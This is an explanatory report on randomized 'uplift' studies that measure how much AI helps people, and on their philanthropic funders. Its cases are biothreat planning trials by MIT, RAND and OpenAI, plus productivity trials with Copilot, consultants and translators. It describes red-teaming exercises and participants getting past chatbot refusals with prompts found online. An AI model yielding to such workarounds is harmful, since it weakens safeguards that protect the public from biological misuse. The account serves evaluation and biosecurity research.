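# Philanthropic funding of human studies that measure how much AI helps people

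## What an uplift study measures and who pays for one

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give two comparable groups the same task, let only one group use the AI, and compare the results. The uplift is the improvement that comes from having the AI. Since 2023, researchers have run such studies with novices in biology, software developers, and workers in fields such as law and customer service. AI companies have run some on their own models, and philanthropic funders have paid for others. Some of those funders care about AI mainly because of the harm it might do.

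The term "uplift" implies improvement, but the change may not be for the better. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer for that reason in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, but use it because it is already established.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Most testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model works through with no human user. Benchmarks are quick to rerun and good for ranking models, but they don't measure uplift, which is the difference between how well people perform with a model and without it. A model might answer 90% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, yet someone who could have found the same answers in a textbook would save only a little time by using it, and someone who couldn't follow the answers would gain nothing.

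The gap can be wide in biology. Experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks, using technical vocabulary, and an expert who gets a bad answer can recognise it and ask a sharper question. A novice may be unable to do either, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, their account of a 2025 wet-lab study (one in which participants do physical laboratory work). Much of that work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, such as keeping a dish of cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Benchmarks can also understate how much a model helps, because a competent user may catch its mistakes and do better with it than the model does alone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has proposed scoring the human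 and the AI as a team, partly for this reason.

For some years the gap mattered little for safety testing, because if a model did worse than experts on written questions, its developer could take that as a sign that the model would not make anyone dangerous. Scores then rose, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of its researchers helped run the wet-lab study. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, because someone still has to carry out the work. METR concludes that benchmarks alone can no longer settle how much risk there is.

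### Forty beginners and a radio

In a hypothetical trial, researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people build a working radio from a box of parts. They recruit forty adults who have never held a soldering iron and assign twenty to the AI arm, where they may use the chatbot and the ordinary internet. The other twenty form the control arm and may use only the internet.

A random-number generator assigns participants to the two groups, which makes the study a randomized controlled trial (RCT). If participants chose for themselves, the keenest tinkerers might all pick the chatbot, and nobody could tell whether the chatbot or their enthusiasm explained their success in building radios. With random assignment, the groups can still differ at the start, but only by chance, which statisticians know how to account for.

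Before anyone starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the one result that will serve as the main test. Here, it is whether the radio picks up a station by the end of the day. They state this in a pre-registration, a dated public record of the design and the planned analysis. They will also record other outcomes, such as the hours worked, the number of bad joints and the participants' confidence. If the chatbot makes no difference and the researchers test twenty unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks like a real effect is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With the primary outcome on record, they cannot pick a chance result and call it the main finding.

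By the end of the day, eight of the 20 people in the AI arm (40%) and five of the 20 in the control arm (25%) have a working radio. The difference is 15 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm, is 40/25 = 1.6. Both numbers are useful because a rise from 1% to 1.6% would also give a risk ratio of 1.6.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the trial, is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60)/20 + (0.25 × 0.75)/20, or about 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference gives a 95% confidence interval of −14 to +44 points. Intervals calculated this way capture the true value in about 95 trials out of 100. (For samples this small, statisticians prefer more exact methods, which move the limits somewhat.) The interval includes zero, so this is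 a null result, meaning the trial does not distinguish the chatbot's effect from no effect.

That does not come close to showing that the chatbot has no effect. The table compares the trial with two other invented trials, each with identical results in its two arms.

| Working radios, AI arm | Working radios, control arm | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
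| 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | +15 (−14 to +44) | 1.6 (0.63 to 4.1) |
| 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 (−27 to +27) | 1.0 (0.34 to 2.9) |
| 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 0 (−5 to +5) | 1.0 (0.81 to 1.24) |

The observed difference in the middle row is zero, but the data are compatible with a chatbot that almost triples the success rate or one that cuts it to a third. Only the bottom row gives grounds for saying that any effect is small, though news headlines would probably describe the last two trials the same way.

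Researchers can anticipate this problem by calculating the trial's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot raises the success rate from 25% to 40%, a trial with twenty people in each arm has a power of about 17%, so it would fail to detect the effect about five times out of six. To reach 80%, a common target, the researchers would need roughly 150 people in each arm. Paskov and colleagues discussed sixteen studies with the people who ran them. Those studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people split evenly between the arms, the radio trial would have a power of a little under 40%.

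A trial needs more participants when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate, it needs about 60 people in each arm if the rate rises from 25% to 50%, and about 435 if it rises from 5% to 10%. Researchers have to guess the control arm's success rate before they start. If the task turns out much harder than they guessed, the trial may be too small to detect a doubling.

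### What the comparison depends on

An uplift estimate measures AI's benefit relative to whatever help the control arm has. Some researchers allow control participants a basic internet search, while others allow human experts or different software. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Software developers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so its measured benefit depends on whether the control arm keeps autocomplete.

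Control participants can also cheat, since a chatbot is much easier to get than a trial drug. If a fifth of the radio trial's control arm secretly used one, that arm's expected success rate would rise from 25% to 28%, and the expected difference between the arms would be 12 points instead of the true 15. Participants will also know which arm they are in, because researchers can't disguise the lack of a chatbot with a placebo. People who expect the AI to help may try harder, or may trust it when they should not. The researchers can still keep the person who judges the radios from knowing who built them.

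A trial's result depends on the participants' skill as well as on what the model can do. Getting the best help a model can give, through prompting, tools and practice, is usually called elicitation. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today and a lot after six months of practice. An ordinary trial measures how much one set of models helps one kind of participant with one task now, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how much it will help people once they have learned to use it.

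### Novices, experts and the average worker

Uplift studies also differ in whom they are about. The radio trial tests whether AI lets novices do something they could not do without it. This is the kind of uplift that worries specialists in biological weapons, and the natural outcome to measure is pass or fail. Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists, so they use students and other volunteers, who have different motives and much less to lose. Researchers also have to limit each study to one route to the goal, so a null result leaves the other routes untested.

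A pass rate is nearly useless in studies of experts, because nearly all of them would succeed without AI. Researchers instead time the work or have judges grade it, to see whether AI makes experts faster or their work better. They can also randomize tasks instead of people, so that the same expert does some tasks with AI and some without. This keeps differences between people from skewing the comparison, though habits picked up on the AI tasks may affect how experts do the others. Experts' time is also expensive, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

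Economists and employers tend to ask instead whether the average worker produces more. To find out, researchers need large groups in real workplaces and an outcome such as cases closed per hour. Some companies hand out new software in stages, and when logistics decide who gets it first, the workers still waiting can serve as a comparison group at almost no extra cost. An average rise of 5% in output might mean that everyone gained 5%, or that one worker in ten gained 50% and the rest gained nothing. The two may be equivalent for an employer's budget, but they are very different for someone worried about misuse, since a single person with a dangerous new ability could matter more than the average.

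Evidence therefore transfers poorly between beginners and specialists. A chatbot that gives beginners what they lack may not help a specialist, and a specialist may get help from it that a beginner wouldn't think to ask for.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, funds work on risks from AI and biology, among other causes. In 2023 it invited proposals for research on the effects of language models, including randomized trials. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page reports more than 140 grants and $260 million for that programme alone. At least some of the money has come from the foundation Good Ventures, whose *Altruistic Technology Labs* records a 2019 biosecurity grant of $440,525 made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

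Sentinel Bio is younger and was still "launching soon" in 2024, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*, a profile of Sentinel Bio's chief executive and co-founder, calls it a philanthropic fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Sentinel Bio states on its home page that it pools unrestricted money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and that they have no influence over its research or grants. The page doesn't name any of them, so readers can't use it to check their independence from the fund's decisions.

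The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit founded in 2023. According to its *Our mission* page, member companies fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. When the Forum pays for a trial of its members' models, the money comes from the companies whose models are being tested, even if no single company controls it.

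The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is the family foundation of a Hewlett-Packard co-founder and his wife. Hong and colleagues name it, with Sentinel Bio and the Forum, as a funder of the 2025 wet-lab trial.

One reason a grantmaker worried about AI might fund these studies, rather than work that makes AI safer directly, is that experts disagree about the size of the problem. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, which announced Open Philanthropy's call, Cotra (2023) contrasted experts who expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually everything within decades with others who thought its abilities were overstated. A funder that does not know which group is right cannot know how much to spend on safeguards, or how soon. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum gives a more practical reason for backing the wet-lab trial: the findings should help to map the risks of misuse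 and build protections into the models.

AI companies could pay for all of this themselves, and some do run trials. But a careful trial can take many weeks, and METR observes that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Company results may also stay private. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues did not expect to publish three of their sixteen studies, for commercial or security reasons. An outside funder can wait longer and make publication a condition of the grant.

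A foundation also has a stake in a study's result. A foundation that has spent years warning about AI and biological weapons would find a large uplift easier to explain to its donors than a null result, so the reasons for naming the primary outcome in advance apply to its trials as much as to a company's.

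## The first biological planning exercises, 2023 to early 2024

In 2023, AI companies and biosecurity researchers began to warn that chatbots could help untrained people misuse biology. Few people know how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to many more. That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that current models could fill in some of the specialist steps in causing biological harm, though "incompletely and unreliably". He added that if progress continued, models might fill in all the missing steps within two to three years (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

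Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model and judging its answers. The company kept the details confidential. It thought that the model's uplift, meaning its advantage over the internet, was probably small but growing. It had not measured this uplift, and *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to do.

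### An hour with chatbots at MIT

A class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already tried something closer to a test with novices. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people, made up of students without a scientific background and some of their instructors, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions per group, and several weaker models. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested ways to work around a lack of skill. One group met no refusals, and the other two got past occasional refusals with prompts they had found online.

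Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. A one-hour exercise with about ten students is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The students could also use search engines, and no group used search engines alone, so nobody knows how much of the material they would have found without chatbots. Soice and colleagues note that the published instructions were so detailed that readers had little need for a chatbot to explain them. The chatbots may have helped more earlier, by telling newcomers what to look for, but showing that would have required a control group.

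The paper's methods section describes the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, without pre-registration or detailed records. The data were the groups' own reports at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues published because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning. The warning was reasonable, since the exercise showed that the safeguards of the time were easy to get around, but it did not measure uplift.

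### Plans written with and without a model

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the comparison that the MIT exercise lacked and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It used red-teaming, in which people play an adversary. RAND gave each of twelve three-person teams one of four fictional scenarios and asked for a written attack plan. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random, with eight in the AI arm and four in the control arm. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

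RAND recommended that a team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. The participants were not novices, but not all of them were specialists in bioterrorism. Mouton and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could supply that expertise better than the internet could.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans' feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning first, followed by the expert who had given the highest, and after discussion everyone submitted a final score. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, because an attack needs both halves to work. One team scored 1.25 for biology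 and 4.50 for operations, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

The combined scores were as follows.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Across both models, the AI arm averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the control arm. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored slightly higher than the control arm and teams using LLM B somewhat lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

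The estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve teams. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the scores in the table runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with a model that improves a plan by most of a point. Mouton and colleagues put the difference their sample could detect at about 1 point, which is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been statistically significant. The study would have had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of that size. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the usual 80% power.

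RAND's headline finding was that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with. The comparison between the arms supports this only weakly. The scores support it somewhat better, since no team in either arm wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory, which required a 7. But perhaps no team could have done that in the time allowed, whatever help it had. Mouton and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

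Three extra teams, all with access to a model, give some idea of how much the results depended on the people. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of all fifteen teams. The third consisted of people highly experienced with language models, whom RAND added after other teams struggled to get useful answers. It scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model. (Only four experts marked that plan, and it skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.) RAND had no similar teams without a model, so the study provides almost no evidence about uplift for people with no knowledge of biology, who were at the centre of the warnings in 2023.

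The models' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users turned to Google instead. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. One team using LLM B said it had got the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the original twelve. RAND did not test models without safeguards, so its null result does not show how much the same models might have helped if they had answered every question.

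RAND's funding statement attributes the money to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donor. Open Philanthropy was one large supporter. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a $5.5 million gift that April, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion. Some of this money may have paid for the study, but neither the funding statement nor the grant records link a particular gift to it. In March 2023, Matheny had raised concerns similar to Amodei's in the Senate, so a positive result would have supported his warning better than the null result.

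### OpenAI's trial and its disputed null result

Within a week of RAND's report, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues published a larger trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI ran the trial itself, on its own model, GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, so each of the four arms had 25 people.

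Participants worked alone to answer five written questions, one on each stage of creating a biological threat. They had up to five hours, and most needed about three. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions and the marking scheme. One of its experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 on each of accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second checked the marks. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how hard participants found the questions.

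| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear change on the other three measures. It described the gains in accuracy as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive, since none of the differences was statistically significant.

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the table isn't good evidence that AI helps experts more than beginners. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it, but OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions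 from the student results.

The argument that followed was about a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the arms on every measure, for every question, in both groups. Making many comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five questions and two groups would make 50 comparisons, and a threshold of 0.1%.

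The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction was wrong for OpenAI's question. The correction suits a long list of unrelated comparisons made without a clear question. OpenAI wanted to know from the start whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test would have answered that. In Marcus's view the correction hid a real effect, though he did not think OpenAI had hidden it deliberately.

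The correction made real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people in each arm and OpenAI's one-sided tests, which look only for improvement, a single comparison has 80% power if the true gain is about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.1%, the gain would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same power. This fits poorly with OpenAI's own statement that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm when the purpose is to give early warning.

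Marcus's other calculations are less convincing. Experts with GPT-4 reached a high score more often than those without it on all five questions, which Marcus compared to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people answered all five questions, so the results are not independent. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every question. Marcus also pointed out that on one question, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, against one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, its users would still have at least that large a lead about 17% of the time by chance, and Marcus chose this question after seeing the results.

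The same objection applies, more weakly, to total accuracy. It is the natural choice for a main test, but OpenAI's report lists five measures without naming a primary outcome. If OpenAI had pre-registered total accuracy as the primary outcome, there would have been little reason to dispute the result. The trial gives moderate evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped biologists write more accurate answers, but its effect on students is unclear.

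Readers interpreted the same results in opposite ways. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk negligible. Semafor quoted the technology site Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease public concern. The result depended too heavily on the choice of test to support either interpretation.

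### What a score on paper can measure

More participants would have settled the statistical argument, but they would also have raised the cost. OpenAI deliberately kept the number low because every participant in such a trial learns something about biological threats. Even a much larger trial would not have shown what a higher score means for real-world risk, and OpenAI said it did not know how many points of accuracy would make an attack more likely.

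Marking schemes also lose information. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense if the mistake would ruin the attempt, but the score doesn't show how close the person came, and a single correction from a better model might be all they needed. RAND's scores had a similar weakness, since two plans could both receive a 4 for quite different reasons.

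Completeness is especially hard to interpret when only one group has a chatbot. Language models write long answers, while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI acknowledged that the gains in completeness it measured might reflect how much participants wrote down rather than how much they found.

Both studies also assessed only written work. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. MITRE (2024), a US research non-profit, lists tacit knowledge, materials and equipment among the obstacles that would remain for most people even with AI help. OpenAI's completeness score was supposed to cover tacit information, but a participant can copy a practical tip into an answer without being able to apply it. A written test may therefore exaggerate the danger.

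Planning exercises may also understate how much AI helps. Someone planning on paper never has an experiment fail, so they never ask the chatbot why it failed. If a model helps beginners most by working out what went wrong at the bench, neither study could have detected it. This possibility went untested until the 2025 wet-lab trial. Meanwhile, company trials continued to score written plans. In a later one, Anthropic found some uplift for novices, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

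The two null results are also less independent than they look. Gryphon Scientific supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges, and helped to design the study. It also wrote and marked the questions for OpenAI's study, which was published days later. This is not improper, as few organisations have the expertise, but any blind spot in Gryphon's idea of a good plan could have affected both results.

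Walsh thought that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, but their headlines were about the risk of an attack and the creation of a threat. Both studies also used models that were soon out of date. RAND's teams worked with models from summer 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from that June, without web browsing or data analysis tools. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk tier for biology. OpenAI later put ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, in that category. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the classification meant that OpenAI saw a risk of meaningful help to novices, so it was a precaution rather than a measurement of uplift.

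## Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for randomized trials and what it paid for

In November 2023, shortly before RAND and OpenAI published their planning studies, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose ways to find out how language models affect ordinary work. Its *Request for Proposals* lists eight kinds of project it might fund. The first is randomized trials that measure how much AI raises people's productivity on real tasks, and the others include opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy AI, and expert forecasts.

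### The case for the call

Open Philanthropy's reasoning started from the disagreement Cotra had described over whether AI would soon outperform professionals. The right safety rules depend on which side is correct, and existing tests weren't bringing the two sides closer to agreement. Open Philanthropy gave an example in its simultaneous call for benchmarks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts of future benchmark scores, but debating the risks did little to bring their views closer.

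A trial is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because it measures whether people finish real work sooner with AI. But it tests only the models available when it is run, and the experts were arguing about models several years away. To learn about those, researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved or compare many models in one trial.

Open Philanthropy excluded trials from its benchmark call, so anyone who wanted to run one had to compete with pollsters and forecasters for funding from its other call. It warned applicants to that second call that it would probably reject more proposals than in the benchmark call, because it expected the proposals to vary more in how well they served its aims. It closed the second call on 3 May 2024 after making about $2 million in grants, some of which went to a panel of expert forecasters. It closed the benchmark call that July after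 making $25 million in grants.

### A survey about side effects

Cotra, who led both calls, worried that better measurement could speed up AI development before the world was ready for very powerful systems. A trial that shows large time savings might attract investment, and a good benchmark gives engineers something to optimise. She believed the benefits outweighed this risk, but wanted to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". If many funders could each launch a risky project and only one does, that funder may be the one that most overestimates the project's value.

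Cotra therefore sent the plan to 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 of them replied. Eleven thought it would do more good than harm, and another 14 leaned that way. Four had no idea, one leaned against it, and nobody was firmly opposed. Even so, 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

The survey is weak evidence about trials in particular. Cotra chose the recipients, and the covering email told them that the benefits outweighed the harm. They were also judging a single plan, modelled on tests of AI agents, that Open Philanthropy later split into the two calls. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, answered "no idea" and objected that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if the measurements showed that AI had become dangerous. His objection applies to trials as much as to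 benchmarks.

### Copilot and the consultants

Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to two existing trials as examples. The first, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server. They randomly gave 45 programmers Copilot and a one-minute introductory video, while the other 50 could search the internet as usual. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed, and timing stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests.

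Thirty-five people in each arm finished. They took an average of 71 minutes to write a web server with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The comparison leaves out 10 people in the AI arm and 15 in the control arm who didn't finish, so the two groups of finishers may not have been comparable, even though people were assigned to the arms at random. Peng and colleagues caution that they set one standard task, unlike work on a large shared project, and did not measure the quality of the code.

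Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Open Philanthropy was therefore asking outside researchers to copy a trial that a company had run on its own product.

The second example was more independent of the model's maker. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) studied 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, with funding from Harvard Business School. They circulated a first version in September 2023. BCG helped to design the tasks and collected the data, but the model was OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. The rest advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. Within each half, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned people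 to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand advice: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |

GPT-4 made consultants faster and better at the shoe launch, but on the brand question it lowered the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points, a risk ratio of 0.77. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details, and many consultants accepted its answer. Graders still rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent, so a manager might not have noticed the errors. The training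 appears to have lowered accuracy further, although chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two AI groups about 8% of the time.

These results can't be averaged into an overall effect of GPT-4 on consulting, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised the tasks beforehand until GPT-4 did well on one set and badly on the other. The experiment shows that both kinds of task exist and that experienced professionals have trouble telling them apart, but it doesn't measure how common each kind is in consultants' work.

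An often-repeated finding from the shoe launch is that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. Those figures compare people's scores with GPT-4 to their own scores on an earlier task, which was also used to sort them into halves. Some people score badly on a first task through bad luck and do better on the next one, with or without AI, so part of the difference probably has nothing to do with GPT-4.

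### Thirteen models and three hundred translators

Each of these trials tested a single AI tool, so neither could show how the benefit grows as models improve. Through the call, Open Philanthropy gave Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, $54,650 for a series of trials on that question. AI researchers already knew that models get predictably better at predicting text as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, increases. Merali wanted to know whether people who use the models also get predictably faster.

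Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators through freelancing websites and randomly assigned each to one of 13 models or to no AI. The translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI and then five more, each of which took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded every text from 1 to 7, and participants earned a $2 bonus for each grade of 6 or more. Merali pre-registered the experiment, with earnings per minute as the preferred measure of productivity.

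With any of the models, the average time per text fell from 601 to 414 seconds, or 31%. Grades rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The main result was that translators using a model with ten times as much training compute took 51 seconds less per text, or 12.3% of the 414-second average, and their grades rose by a quarter of a point. The slower half of the translators gained about four times as much speed as the faster half.

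Merali's fitted line for time can be written as

seconds saved = 51 × log₁₀(k),

where k is the factor by which compute increases. For k = 10 the logarithm is 1 and the saving is 51 seconds. A hundredfold increase saves 102 seconds, and doubling the compute saves only about 15. Merali puts the step between successive numbered GPT models at roughly seventyfold, which works out at 94 seconds, or 23% of the average time. Every further saving of 51 seconds therefore needs ten times more compute than the one before.

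The linear trend can't continue for long, because eight tenfold increases in compute would bring the average translation down to about six seconds. Merali also fitted a curve in which each tenfold increase removes 8.9% of the remaining time, rather than 12.3% of the original time. On that curve, eight increases would leave 47% of the original time. The models in the experiment covered only a little over two tenfold increases, and the two fits give similar predictions over that range. The choice between them matters for Merali's forecast that AI will raise US productivity by at least 6.9% over a decade, because the forecast assumes models with about 100,000 times the compute of the largest ones tested.

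The estimate of 51 seconds is also less certain than its published standard error of 16 seconds suggests. The paper's standard errors follow the formula for independent results, but each translator contributed five texts, and a slow translator is usually slow on all five. If the correlation between one person's times were 0.3, the standard error would be about 23 seconds and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5 to 96 seconds. Merali randomized which translator used which model, so the experiment is good evidence that some models help more than others. It is weaker evidence that compute is the reason, because the larger models also tended to be newer and to come from different companies.

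### The larger experiment with professionals

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also paid for a follow-up. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (a second paper with the same main title), Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. Their tasks, such as revising a report, analysing a test of two web pages or drawing up a project schedule, took 26 minutes on average. Each person had access to one of 13 AI models or to no AI. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

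Merali's main result is that each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8%. Merali dated each model by its release, in months after November 2022, and assigned the control group zero months. About a third of the participants had no AI, so the 8% partly reflects the effect of having a model at all. Among participants who used AI, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6% less time per task, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, a split that depends on this uncertain estimate.

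The simplest comparison in the paper shows no clear effect on speed. After adjusting for profession and task, people with AI finished 143 seconds sooner on tasks that took the control arm almost 27 minutes, but the interval runs from about 6 minutes faster to about a minute and a half slower. Merali also reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81%. Both results can hold because a few very quick submissions can pull up average earnings per minute. For example, two people who each take 30 minutes over a $15 task earn $0.50 a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 50, their average time is still 30 minutes, but their average earnings are $0.90 a minute.

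The 81% figure also overstates the gain. Merali divided the gain of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, a figure that depends on which profession and task the regression uses as its baseline. The control arm averaged $0.98 a minute, and the unadjusted gain is $0.49, or 50%. That is still large, and graders also scored the work done with AI 0.6 points higher out of 7, so AI clearly helped these professionals.

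Pre-registration gives less protection here than it could have. In May 2025, Merali registered a plan for 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, with 16 models. The paper reports on twice as many people in three professions, with 13 models. There may be good reasons for the changes, and a larger sample is usually an improvement. But the paper cites the registration number of the translation experiment, so readers who look it up will find the plan for a different study.

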